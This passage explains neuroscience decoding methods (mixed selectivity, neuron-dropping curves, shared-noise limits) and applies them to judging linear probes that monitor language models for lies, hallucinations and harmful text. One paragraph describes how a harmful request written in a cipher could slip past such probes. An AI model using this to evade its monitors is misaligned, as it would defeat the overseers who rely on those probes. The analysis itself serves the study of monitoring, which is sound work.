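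The researchers estimated how many dimensions the average responses to these conditions spanned. Neurons with pure or linear mixed selectivity could have produced at most eight: one for a constant, one for the version of the task, and three for each picture. The researchers divided the conditions into two groups in many different ways and counted how many of the divisions a linear classifier could learn. This count grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, so they could use it to estimate that number. On correct trials, the estimate was close to the maximum of 24.

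They also tested whether mixed responses carry information about a single variable. To remove each neuron's pure selectivity for, say, the version of the task, they altered the recordings so that its average response was the same in both versions. The population still carried the information, and decoding improved as they added neurons. A linear readout could not get all 24 conditions right, because the average of any weighted sum would be the same for both versions. But it could get up to 23 right if its score for the last one were wrong by a large enough margin.

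The monkeys' mistakes gave the most important result on whether the brain uses nonlinear mixing. When the monkeys recalled the pictures wrongly, the neural responses had fewer dimensions, but the pictures' identity was as easy to decode as on correct trials, so the monkeys had apparently not just failed to see or remember them. When the researchers removed the nonlinear part of the responses, correct and wrong trials no longer differed in their number of dimensions. This is good evidence that nonlinear mixing helps the animal choose the right action, and it counts against the view that mixed signals are only a side effect of random wiring.

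Other experiments have given conflicting results. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports on mice that had to turn left or right depending on the XOR of two cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried 86% less information about the XOR on error trials than on correct ones. But the XOR was the answer to the task, so the result shows that this particular combination matters without showing that a generally rich code matters.

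By contrast, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found no decrease on error trials in monkeys. It measured the average F-score for the interaction between variables, which in prefrontal cortex was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. But an F-score compares an effect with noise, and its average is about 1 when there is no effect. The interaction was hardly measurable on correct trials in this comparison, so it had little room to fall on error trials.

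None of these experiments changed the neurons' activity, so a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the poorer code. And even if the animal needs a high-dimensional code, it may not use every distinction in it. A code in which all 35 splits are readable could be valuable because the animal can't know in advance which few it will need, and the other splits would then be by-products.

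### Separating conditions and generalising across them

A code that separates every condition can still generalise poorly. Suppose each of four units responds in only one of the four conditions of $a$ and $b$. A linear probe can read any split of the conditions from these units. But if a researcher trains a probe for $a$ using only conditions in which $b$ is 0, the probe learns to compare the two units that respond in those conditions. Both are silent when $b$ is 1, so the probe's score is the same whether $a$ is 0 or 1, and it does no better than chance.

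With one unit for $a$ and another for $b$, the same training works perfectly. The probe learns to put its weight on the unit for $a$, whose response does not depend on $b$. However, a linear probe cannot read the XOR of $a$ and $b$ from these two units.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned this contrast into two measurements. Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all balanced splits of the conditions. Cross-condition generalisation performance is a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training data, averaged over different choices of which to leave out. They call a variable abstract if its cross-condition performance is significantly better than if the conditions lay at random positions. Ordinary held-out testing is much easier because the training data include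 examples from every condition.

Improving one of the two measures usually worsens the other, but a compromise is possible. For example, a code can have one unit for $a$, one for $b$, and a third whose response is $k$ when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1 and zero otherwise. Without noise, XOR is readable for any $k$ above zero. A probe for $a$ trained with $b$ at 0 must separate the activations $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,0,k)$. The plane halfway between them has weights $(1,0,k)$ and a threshold of $(1+k^2)/2$.

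When $b$ is 1, the activations are $(0,1,k)$ and $(1,1,0)$, and their scores are $k^2$ and 1. If $k$ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.625 and the scores are 0.25 and 1, so the probe classifies both correctly. It stays right while $k$ is below 1. Above 1, it gets both wrong, because it depends mainly on XOR, whose relation to $a$ reverses when $b$ changes. With noise, a very small $k$ would make XOR hard to read, so the best compromise is an intermediate $k$.

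Bernardi and colleagues found such a compromise in monkeys. For each of four images, the monkeys had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for only two of the images. Every 50 to 70 trials, the task switched without warning between two contexts, changing the correct action and the reward for every image. The monkeys could identify the context only from recent experience. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the change, which suggests that they had worked out the context.

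Four images in two contexts give eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Three of these splits corresponded to context, reward and correct action. Neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of prefrontal cortex represented several variables in an abstract form, and a linear decoder could still read many other splits from their activity. Simulated networks showed the same pattern. A high shattering dimensionality therefore doesn't imply that a population represents all decodable variables alike, because cross-condition testing can find some that it represents in a more orderly way.

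Frank's tests of political sensitivity, which held out one topic at a time, were cross-condition tests in this sense. A probe can still pass such a test by using a cue common to all the conditions, or a distinction already present in the input. It can also fail even when the activations specify $a$ completely, as in the example with one unit per condition, where a probe must be trained on both values of $b$ to decode $a$.

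### How learning changes the code

When an animal doesn't know which variables matter, a rich code preserves distinctions it may need. Once the animal has learned the rule, we might expect it to drop the distinctions it doesn't need. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, tested this by recording from two monkeys, starting with their first session on a new rule. The monkeys saw a blue or green colour followed by a square or a diamond. Blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not, so the reward depended on the XOR of colour and shape. The shapes could also be narrow or broad, but this didn't affect the reward.

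The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons as the monkeys learned, moving the electrodes between sessions to reach new cells. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes fixed, but they increasingly looked away early when a trial would bring no reward, so they had evidently learned something about the rule.

In the first of four learning stages, linear decoders could read colour, shape and the XOR of colour and shape, and the neurons' responses were consistent with random mixing. By the last stage, decoding of colour, shape and width had worsened, but decoding of XOR had not. Average decoding accuracy over all 35 splits of the eight conditions had also fallen. The neurons were now closer to a model in which they respond strongly only to XOR. Such neurons have nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, but they are specialised for the XOR rule.

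Cross-condition decoding of XOR rose strongly at the same time. Wójcik and colleagues point out that this could reflect the monkeys expecting a reward or preparing to move, instead of an abstract rule. They therefore ran a second experiment with two new colours, pink and khaki, which had the same meanings as blue and green. They analysed the period before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether they would be rewarded.

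Over the course of learning, decoders trained on one pair of colours became better at distinguishing the two meanings in the other pair. An ordinary probe would have missed this change, because ordinary decoding worked equally well early and late in learning. Early on, a neuron's preference within the old pair did not predict its preference within the new one (the correlation was −0.15, not significantly different from zero). By the last stage, the correlation was 0.37, and cross-condition decoding had risen to about the level of ordinary decoding.

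The fall in dimensionality seems to conflict with Rigotti and colleagues' finding that higher dimensionality goes with better performance. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference. Their monkeys practised the whole task from the start, for five weeks, and width was never relevant. In many other experiments, animals learn a task piece by piece, or information matters in only some blocks of trials, which may encourage the brain to keep it available. Wójcik and colleagues also mention the suggestion that a high-dimensional code could prevent interference when an animal performs several tasks in series.

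A language model performs far more tasks than any of these monkeys, and a property of the text that is irrelevant to one request may be essential to the next. If the same reasoning applies, we should expect training to leave many distinctions readable. Training may also make the important distinctions easier to carry over to new conditions, but we could not identify them from a probe's ordinary accuracy.

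### Mixed neurons in language models

Researchers also found neurons in language models that responded to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A weighted sum of the units' activations can still recover a feature fairly well if few other features are active at the same time.

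Superposition packs many variables into few dimensions, whereas nonlinear mixing spreads a few variables over many. A unit in superposition may respond to both cats and cars, but these responses can simply add up, which is called linear mixed selectivity. In that case, the unit makes the combination "a cat in a car" no easier for a probe to detect.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. Recent experiments also suggest that neurons are more orderly than many researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description of a model's computation in terms of MLP neurons is as sparse as one in terms of the features of sparse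 autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into simpler parts.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons do as well as what activates them. An MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so a researcher can check which words that list makes more likely. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes "John" both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron may look far more mixed than its contribution is if researchers judge it only by the texts that activate it.

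Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known mixed neurons in image models. He splits each neuron into its positive and negative activations and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

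In the same essay, he describes training versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had neurons for broad concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger versions had neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of neurons, we would expect single neurons in small networks to respond to unrelated things instead.

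Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons could also be used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, compared with random text. Strong activations were the easiest to describe and mattered most to the model's performance.

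That result came from one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% in each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because larger models have many more neurons. The number also rose with size in three other families, by a factor of between 1.4 and about 6. These figures measure how many neurons matter at once, not how many things each one responds to. Even if every neuron had one clear function, processing a single token in a large model would still involve a great many functions.

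### What a probe's success would mean

If random nonlinear mixing dominated a model's activations, a lie probe's success would mean very little, because probes for many arbitrary combinations would succeed too. The probe would probably also fail on kinds of lies it had not been trained on. Success would be somewhat more informative under superposition, since the probe might have found a direction the model uses to store a feature. The main risk would then be interference, where several overlapping features together raise a true answer's lie score.

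If most neurons have one job, a researcher can look for the neurons whose job is relevant. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So some of the information needed to recognise harmful text is available in neurons with a relevant job. The trained classifiers might do better because they combine weaker signals, including by-products, across many units, or because they learn how a particular dataset separates harmful text from harmless text.

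Most probes read the residual stream, where Linsefors does expect compression, so tidy neurons do not guarantee tidy directions for a probe. But one can still trace a probe's score back to the neurons. If neuron $j$ has activation $n_j$ and adds $n_j v_j$ to the stream, a probe with weights $w$ gets the following contribution from all the neurons in earlier layers, leaving aside any rescaling along the way:

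$$\sum_j n_j\,(w \cdot v_j)$$

The rest of the score comes from the token's starting list, the attention outputs and the constant. A linear probe on the stream is therefore also a linear probe on all the earlier MLP neurons, with weight $w \cdot v_j$ on neuron $j$. If a few neurons related to deception supplied most of a lie probe's score, that would point towards a mechanism, whereas thousands of small contributions from neurons related to tone, subject and sentence length would make a by-product more likely. The number of neurons alone would not settle the question, because Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

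## Neuron-dropping curves and what their shape can show

Neuroscientists use a neuron-dropping curve, which plots a decoder's accuracy against the number of neurons it may use, to see how many neurons the decoder needs. The same test can be applied to a probe that draws on thousands of units. The average curve alone cannot establish how widely a signal is spread across a layer, though the signal seems widespread if the probe still works on a random tenth of the units and confined to a few units if it fails. Knowing how widely the signal is spread would still not settle whether the network has a mechanism for the variable being decoded.

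### Dropping neurons at random

Lebedev (2014), in *How to read neuron-dropping curves?*, credits the method to the study from 2000 in which Wessberg and colleagues predicted monkeys' arm movements. It has five steps:

1. Draw $k$ units at random, without drawing any unit twice.
2. Fit a new decoder that uses only those units.
3. Score the decoder on data that played no part in the fitting.
4. Repeat with other random draws of $k$ units and average the scores.
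5. Do the same for other values of $k$.

*Live Spike Sorting of Large-scale Neural Recordings* describes a typical procedure. A decoder used the neurons' firing rates to identify the correct direction out of 12. The number of neurons increased in steps of 10, with five random draws at each step, and every draw was tested on held-out data through 20-fold cross-validation.

A curve also allows a fair comparison between groups of different sizes. Soyuhos, Zirnsak and colleagues (2026), in *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex*, compared 168 neurons whose background activity fluctuated quickly with 212 whose activity fluctuated slowly. The decoder had to identify which of 24 locations a stimulus appeared in. They summarised each curve by the area under it, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect decoding at every size. Between 50 and 200 milliseconds after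 a single stimulus appeared, the fast neurons did better (0.31 against 0.27). Between 200 and 500 milliseconds, the slow ones did slightly better (0.18 against 0.17).

Fitting a new decoder for every draw makes the curve measure how much information $k$ units hold, rather than how far one particular decoder depends on the missing units. Suppose each of 1,000 units averages 0 for true answers and 1 for lies, and a probe adds them up and flags any total above 500. If a researcher silences 900 units and keeps the old probe, the average total for lies falls to 100, so the probe flags almost nothing. A new probe on the remaining 100 units, with a threshold of 50, might still do quite well.

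Researchers usually draw these curves from recordings after the experiment. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, instead removed neurons while a monkey was using a brain-machine interface. When they removed three of the 10 or 15 neurons, accuracy fell by more than half from above 95%, and the average time to reach a target on successful trials rose from 2.5 to 5.3 seconds. Lebedev knew of no other study that had tested groups of different sizes in real time.

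### Plateaus that come from the sample

Several research groups had reported that brain-machine interfaces gain little beyond about 50 neurons, and a 2013 paper concluded that larger recordings would not help. Lebedev examined the claim with simulated neurons. Each neuron's firing rate was the sum of a signal, noise unique to that neuron, and noise shared by all the neurons. Lebedev trained a linear regression to recover the signal from ten minutes of activity, then measured the correlation between the decoded and true signals over another ten minutes.

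With a fixed sample of 50 neurons, the curve seemed to level off, and the scores of different draws moved closer together as the draws approached 50. The scores converged because the draws were becoming nearly identical, since any two sets of 49 neurons from a sample of 50 share at least 48. When Lebedev drew sets of the same sizes from 5,000 neurons with the same range of tuning, the scores stayed scattered and the curve did not level off. In a test that went up to 500 neurons, the curve was still rising well beyond 50.

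The amount of overlap explains the difference in scatter. Two random sets of 40 neurons share 32 on average if they come from a sample of 50, and usually none if they come from 5,000. So a narrow scatter near the full sample of 50 does not show how much a fifty-first neuron would add.

Decoding also keeps improving as neurons are added in real recordings of several hundred neurons. Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, combined neural activity from two or three monkeys to move a simulated arm, using up to 783 neurons in all. Decoding was usually best with every neuron from every monkey, except for one of the three coordinates when three monkeys were used. Adding fewer than ten cells from another monkey sometimes made decoding slightly worse.

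A researcher can read every unit in a layer of a language model, so the right-hand end of the curve shows the probe's accuracy for the whole layer rather than for a small sample of it. The scatter in accuracy between draws still shrinks towards that end, but this is not evidence that the units are interchangeable, because larger draws share more of the same units.

Lebedev also drew ranked curves, which add neurons from best to worst. In populations of 50, 500 and 5,000 neurons, the best 30 to 50 did practically as well as the whole population. Large samples still helped, because the best neurons out of 5,000 were better than the best out of 500. The ranking should come from the training data. If it comes from the test data, neurons that did well by luck are added first, which makes the left-hand end of the curve too high.

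### One informative unit or a thousand

A worked example shows why the average needs the scatter and the ranked curve beside it. Let $d'$ be the distance between a probe's average scores for lies and for true answers, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, and accuracy is

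$$\Phi(d'/2)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its average. A layer of 1,000 units with $d' = 6$ gives $\Phi(3)$, or 99.9%.

This layer could be built in two very different ways. In an "equal shares" layer, each unit carries the same weak signal with independent noise. Adding up $k$ units multiplies the signal by $k$ but the noise only by $\sqrt{k}$, so

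$$d'(k) = 6\sqrt{k/1000}$$

A probe on a random tenth of the units has a $d'$ of 1.9 and an accuracy of about 83%. In a "single unit" layer, one unit carries the whole signal and the other 999 carry only noise. A random draw of $k$ units includes that unit with probability $k/1000$, and otherwise the probe performs at chance. Its average accuracy on a random tenth is about 55%.

| Units drawn | Equal shares: accuracy | Single unit: average accuracy | Single unit: draws that include it |
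|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 50.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 82.9% | 55.0% | 10% |
| 500 | 98.3% | 74.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |

Both averages rise steadily. In the single-unit layer, the average for draws of 100 units is 55% because one draw in ten reaches 99.9% and the other nine are at chance. In the equal-shares layer, every draw of 100 units gives about 83%. The ranked curves differ even more, because the best unit alone reaches 99.9% in the single-unit layer and 54% in the equal-shares layer.

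A researcher who makes only five draws at each size can miss this. When each draw takes 100 units from the single-unit layer, all five leave out the informative unit 59% of the time, and the curve is then at chance with hardly any scatter.

Lebedev found the same gradual rise in a simulated population with one informative neuron and 49 that produced only noise, and similar curves with two or five informative neurons. A random draw of 25 neurons includes at least one informative neuron 50% of the time if the population has one, 76% if it has two and 97% if it has five. With five, the average curve bends much as it would if the signal were widely shared. Lebedev therefore recommends showing the ranked curve and each neuron's contribution alongside the average.

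The example contains another kind of false plateau. Between 500 and 1,000 units in the equal-shares layer, $d'$ grows from 4.2 to 6, but accuracy rises only 1.6 points because it is already close to 100%. A plot of $d'$ would show this growth, although $d'$ itself can level off if the units share noise.

### Rotating the units

Together, the average, the scatter and the ranked curve give a good picture of how a signal lies across a set of units. They depend on which units the researcher has chosen, however, and a different choice can give the opposite picture. Take four units with independent, normally distributed noise of equal strength, and let $h_1$ alone separate lies from true answers, with $d' = 6$. Now define four new units:

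$$\begin{aligned}
n_1 &= \tfrac12(h_1+h_2+h_3+h_4)\\
n_2 &= \tfrac12(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)\\
n_3 &= \tfrac12(h_1-h_2+h_3-h_4)\\
n_4 &= \tfrac12(h_1-h_2-h_3+h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

This is a rotation, so it preserves distances between activations. Each new unit has half the signal of $h_1$ and the same noise, which gives it a $d'$ of 3. A probe on a randomly chosen old unit is right 62% of the time on average, compared with 93% for a probe on any one of the new units. Similarly, a suitable rotation of 1,000 units turns the table's single-unit layer into the equal-shares layer.

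A probe that can use all the units can be as accurate after the change as before. Half the sum of the four new units is $h_1$, and a rotation, like any invertible matrix, preserves every distinction a linear probe could already make. If a later layer uses $h_1$, adjusting that layer's weights to match keeps its computation the same.

Rotation can therefore change a dropping curve from one extreme to the other without creating or removing a mechanism. The curve shows how a signal is distributed across the chosen units, but it cannot establish whether a mechanism exists. A single unit may carry a signal that no later layer uses, while a model may have a mechanism for computing a variable and store the result along a direction that involves thousands of units.

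This matters most for the residual stream, since the model could compute the same thing with the whole stream rotated. Li and Subramani found enormous values in a few of the stream's units, and a random rotation would spread those values over many units, so in practice the units are not completely arbitrary. Still, a curve over stream units may reflect the coordinates more than the model.

MLP neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, and the function sets negative numbers to zero. The outputs are 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0, which the function leaves unchanged. Rotating back gives 1 and −1, so the rotation has changed the computation. A curve over MLP neurons thus shows how many actual parts of the model carry a signal. Testing whether the model uses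 that signal requires ablation.

A researcher can check how much the choice of units matters by applying a random rotation to the activations and plotting the curve again. If only a few units carried the signal, rotation should raise average probe performance on small samples of units and reduce the variation between samples. The curve should change little if many units already shared the signal.

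### Grammar from about ten units

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to recognise grammatical sentences from the activation at the last token. For training, they used 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, along with copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They tested the probes on a benchmark of 67,000 pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. In six models, the best layer's probe had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.79. Using the model's own probability for each sentence, adjusted for length, gave an AUROC of only about 0.6.

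Wang and colleagues ran a version of the dropping experiment on the combined activations of all layers, about 131,000 units in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a probe with a penalty that forces most weights to exactly zero, and adjusted the penalty until between 0.01% and 0.5% of the weights remained. Then they fitted an ordinary probe to the surviving units and compared it with the average of probes on 30 random sets of the same size. Probes still worked well on only 0.01% of the units, or about ten, when the penalty had chosen them. Random sets also carried some of the signal, and the chosen units had their largest advantage in the smallest sets.

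The random sets are evidence that many units carry information about grammaticality, beyond the handful of neurons to which Wang and colleagues suggest it could be localised. If only 100 units in the whole model carried it, a random 0.01% of the units would include one of them about 1% of the time, and average performance across the random sets would be indistinguishable from chance.

These are also residual-stream units, so the number a probe needs depends on the coordinates. The method of choosing the units also depends on the coordinates, because a direction that involves ten units in one set may involve thousands in another. The more common penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, avoids this problem because a rotation doesn't change that sum.

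### Hallucination detectors on random neurons

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, used MLP neurons to predict whether a model was about to answer a factual question wrongly. They read the neurons at the last token of the prompt. For each neuron, they measured how much the average effect of its nonlinear step differed between questions the model answered correctly and questions it got wrong. They then ranked all the model's neurons by this difference, scaled by how strongly each neuron writes to the residual stream.

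The first comparison used sets with as many neurons as the residual stream has units, less than 1% of the neurons in the model. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on held-out questions.

| Input to the probe | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons, average of 50 sets | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low-ranked neurons with varied activations | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
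| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Residual stream at the last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The random sets did slightly better than the top-ranked neurons in all three models, even though they contained, on average, fewer than 1% of those top-ranked neurons. This is probably because the ranking scores each neuron separately. Two neurons that carry the same information with the same errors can both rank high, but the second adds nothing to the first. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many highly ranked neurons in later layers overlap like this. The lowest-ranked neurons performed near chance, so the signal is widespread but not present in every neuron.

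For smaller sets, of 4 to 256 neurons, they used a stricter control, drawing 250 random sets with exactly as many neurons from each layer as the selected set. The top-ranked neurons lay mostly in the upper layers, so a comparison with neurons from anywhere in the model would have confounded the choice of neuron with the choice of layer. They also selected the neurons on one collection of questions and refitted only the probe's weights on two others, so chance patterns in the new data could not affect the selection.

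On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the average for random neurons in every model and at every set size, by the widest margin in the smallest sets. Just 16 of them outperformed a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the selected neurons were ahead in sets of up to 64 neurons in Mistral and, narrowly, up to 128 in Llama, but they never beat the random average in Qwen. Selection thus helps to build a small probe, but other neurons also carry the information.

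In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) obtained similar curves for medical questions in four models, using the MLP neurons of one layer in each. Selected neurons did better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the two curves met at around 300 neurons. Random projections to a few dimensions, which amount to a random rotation followed by dropping most of the dimensions, also kept most of the performance.

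Their curves then fell. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe on 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.815 for a probe on the full layer. The full layer includes those 500 neurons, so it holds at least as much information. But its probe had 14,336 weights to fit with about 17,000 training examples, which is fewer than two examples per weight. By Cover's theorem, a plane can separate almost any labelling of examples in general position at that ratio. The fall is therefore most likely due to the probe overfitting.

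A curve can also reflect a signal other than the one the probe was meant to detect. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four sets of questions with very different error rates. Meditron-7B, for instance, got 74% of the questions wrong in one set and 5% in another. Their counts imply that a score based only on which set a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77 in Meditron-7B and 0.76 in PMC-LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.80 and 0.77 for the probes. For these two models, the curves may mostly show how many neurons distinguish one kind of medical question from another. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same calculation gives 0.67, well below the probe's 0.86, so more of that probe's success must come from differences within the sets.

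### Random chunks of wide image networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, dropped units from image classifiers without fitting a new decoder. They kept a random "chunk" of units in the last hidden layer, set the rest to zero, and let the network's own output layer classify the images. They drew 500 chunks of each size. The output layer's original weights can still work here because the network chooses the class with the highest score, and dropping units at random shrinks all the scores roughly alike.

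For large enough chunks, the test error followed a simple law. If $\varepsilon(w)$ is the error with $w$ units and $\varepsilon_\infty$ the error of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks, then

$$\varepsilon(w) - \varepsilon_\infty \propto w^{-1/2}$$

so that four times as many units halve the excess error. The law began at about 50 units for judging whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, 100 for sorting photographs into 10 classes and 200 for sorting them into 100 classes. The full layers had 512, 512 and 1,024 units. Below these sizes, the error fell faster with each added unit, which suggests that the units were still contributing new features. Above them, further units behaved like repeated measurements of the same features with independent noise, much as in the equal-shares layer.

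This pattern depended on how the researchers trained the network. It disappeared when they trained the same 10-class design on the same photographs without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It was also absent in networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The widest of these had 8,192 units in its last hidden layer, but it still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of those units were not enough to reconstruct the rest. Language models also make errors when predicting their training text, so one cannot assume that a wide layer in a language model holds many complete copies of what a monitor needs.

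## Redundancy, shared noise and the number of independent copies

When many units carry the same signal, each may measure it separately, with its own errors, or all of them may copy one upstream result, including its errors. In both cases, a probe will work on many different subsets of the units. But averaging over more units removes only the separate errors, so reading more units or adding a second probe may help a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

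### Separate errors and inherited errors

Suppose each of $N$ neurons gives a reading of some quantity, such as the direction in which an object is moving. Each reading contains an independent error with variance 1 and an error with variance $\varepsilon$ that all the neurons share. The average of the readings then has an error variance of $1/N + \varepsilon$, which falls towards $\varepsilon$ as $N$ grows.

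Neuroscientists often express precision as linear Fisher information, which is 1 divided by the error variance of the best unbiased linear readout. If $I_0$ is the information the neurons would hold without the shared error, the information they actually hold is

$$I = \frac{1}{1/I_0 + \varepsilon} = \frac{I_0}{1+\varepsilon I_0}$$

*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) restates the formula, which dates from 2014. $I$ stays below $1/\varepsilon$ however large $I_0$ becomes. If each neuron contributes one unit of information and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the limit is 100 units.

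| Neurons | Information with private errors only | Information with a shared error of variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 |

The two columns differ by less than 10% with ten neurons, so the limit is easy to miss in a small recording. A population of 1,000 neurons already reaches 91% of that limit.

The same formula applies to a probe for lies, with the square of $d'$ in place of $I$. In the layer of 1,000 equal units used earlier to illustrate dropping curves, the errors were independent and $d'$ was 6. Suppose a shared error limits $d'$ to 3. A probe on 100 of the units is then right 79% of the time instead of 83%, and a probe on all 1,000 is right 91% of the time instead of 99.9%. Even a probe on 10,000 such units would be right only 93% of the time.

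Shared noise does not always set a limit. If one unit carries the signal plus some noise, and another carries only the same noise, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly. More generally, according to Moosavi and colleagues, a neuron that does not respond to the stimulus can still add information if its noise is correlated with that of the others. Shared noise does set a limit when it shifts the units in the same proportions as a real change in the variable would, because no weighted sum can then separate the two. Moosavi and colleagues prove that if information levels off as one samples more neurons from a fixed population, the noise must contain a component of this kind.

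We can expect such noise in the brain because the cortex receives its input from a smaller population of neurons and inherits the noise in that input along with the signal (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018, *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*). Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, add a source of error outside the animal. Stimulus features irrelevant to the task, such as an object's position when the task is to name the object, also change the neurons' responses and make the relevant feature harder to read.

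In a language model, a probe's shared errors come from variation in the text and from mistakes in the model's earlier processing. Suppose a user writes a harmful request in a cipher and the early layers fail to decode it. The later layers will then process it as a harmless string of letters, and thousands of units may carry the same error. The letters may still be recoverable from the residual stream, but a linear probe is unlikely to decipher them.

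### The limit in mouse visual cortex

Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, looked for the limit in the primary visual cortex of mice. Four mice watched faint striped patterns drift in one of eight directions while the researchers recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once in each of 16 sessions. They measured how much information random groups of neurons held about the difference between two directions 45 degrees apart.

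Information grew with the number of neurons, but each added neuron contributed less than the one before. The researchers then shuffled the repetitions of each stimulus separately for every neuron, which preserved each neuron's own responses but removed the noise it shared with others. After shuffling, information grew linearly, so shared noise had caused the slowdown. The researchers could not have found this from the percentage of correct decisions, which levelled off with and without shuffling.

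To estimate the limit, Kafashan and colleagues rewrote the formula as

$$\frac{1}{I_N} = \frac{1}{cN} + \frac{1}{I_\infty}$$

where $c$ is the information each neuron would add without the limiting noise and $I_\infty$ is the limit. A plot of $1/I_N$ against $1/N$ should then be a straight line, and its height at $1/N = 0$ gives the limit. In the worked example above, that height is 0.01. In one of the recorded sessions it was about 0.023, for a limit of about 43, and it was significantly above zero in every session.

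The formula also implies that $19\,I_\infty/c$ neurons hold 95% of the limit, which is 1,900 neurons in the worked example. For the mice, Kafashan and colleagues estimated that this would take tens of thousands of neurons, in an area that has hundreds of thousands. When they raised the contrast of the pattern, information in the recorded neurons increased in most comparisons in four sessions, and the estimated limit also rose in three of those sessions. This would be expected if the limit depends partly on the quality of the input.

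Redundancy for one distinction did not carry over to another. When neurons were ranked in the best order for one pair of directions, the first 30% or so held 90% of the recorded information about that pair, but only about 55% of the information about a neighbouring pair. An order chosen to work well for all pairs was no better than a random one.

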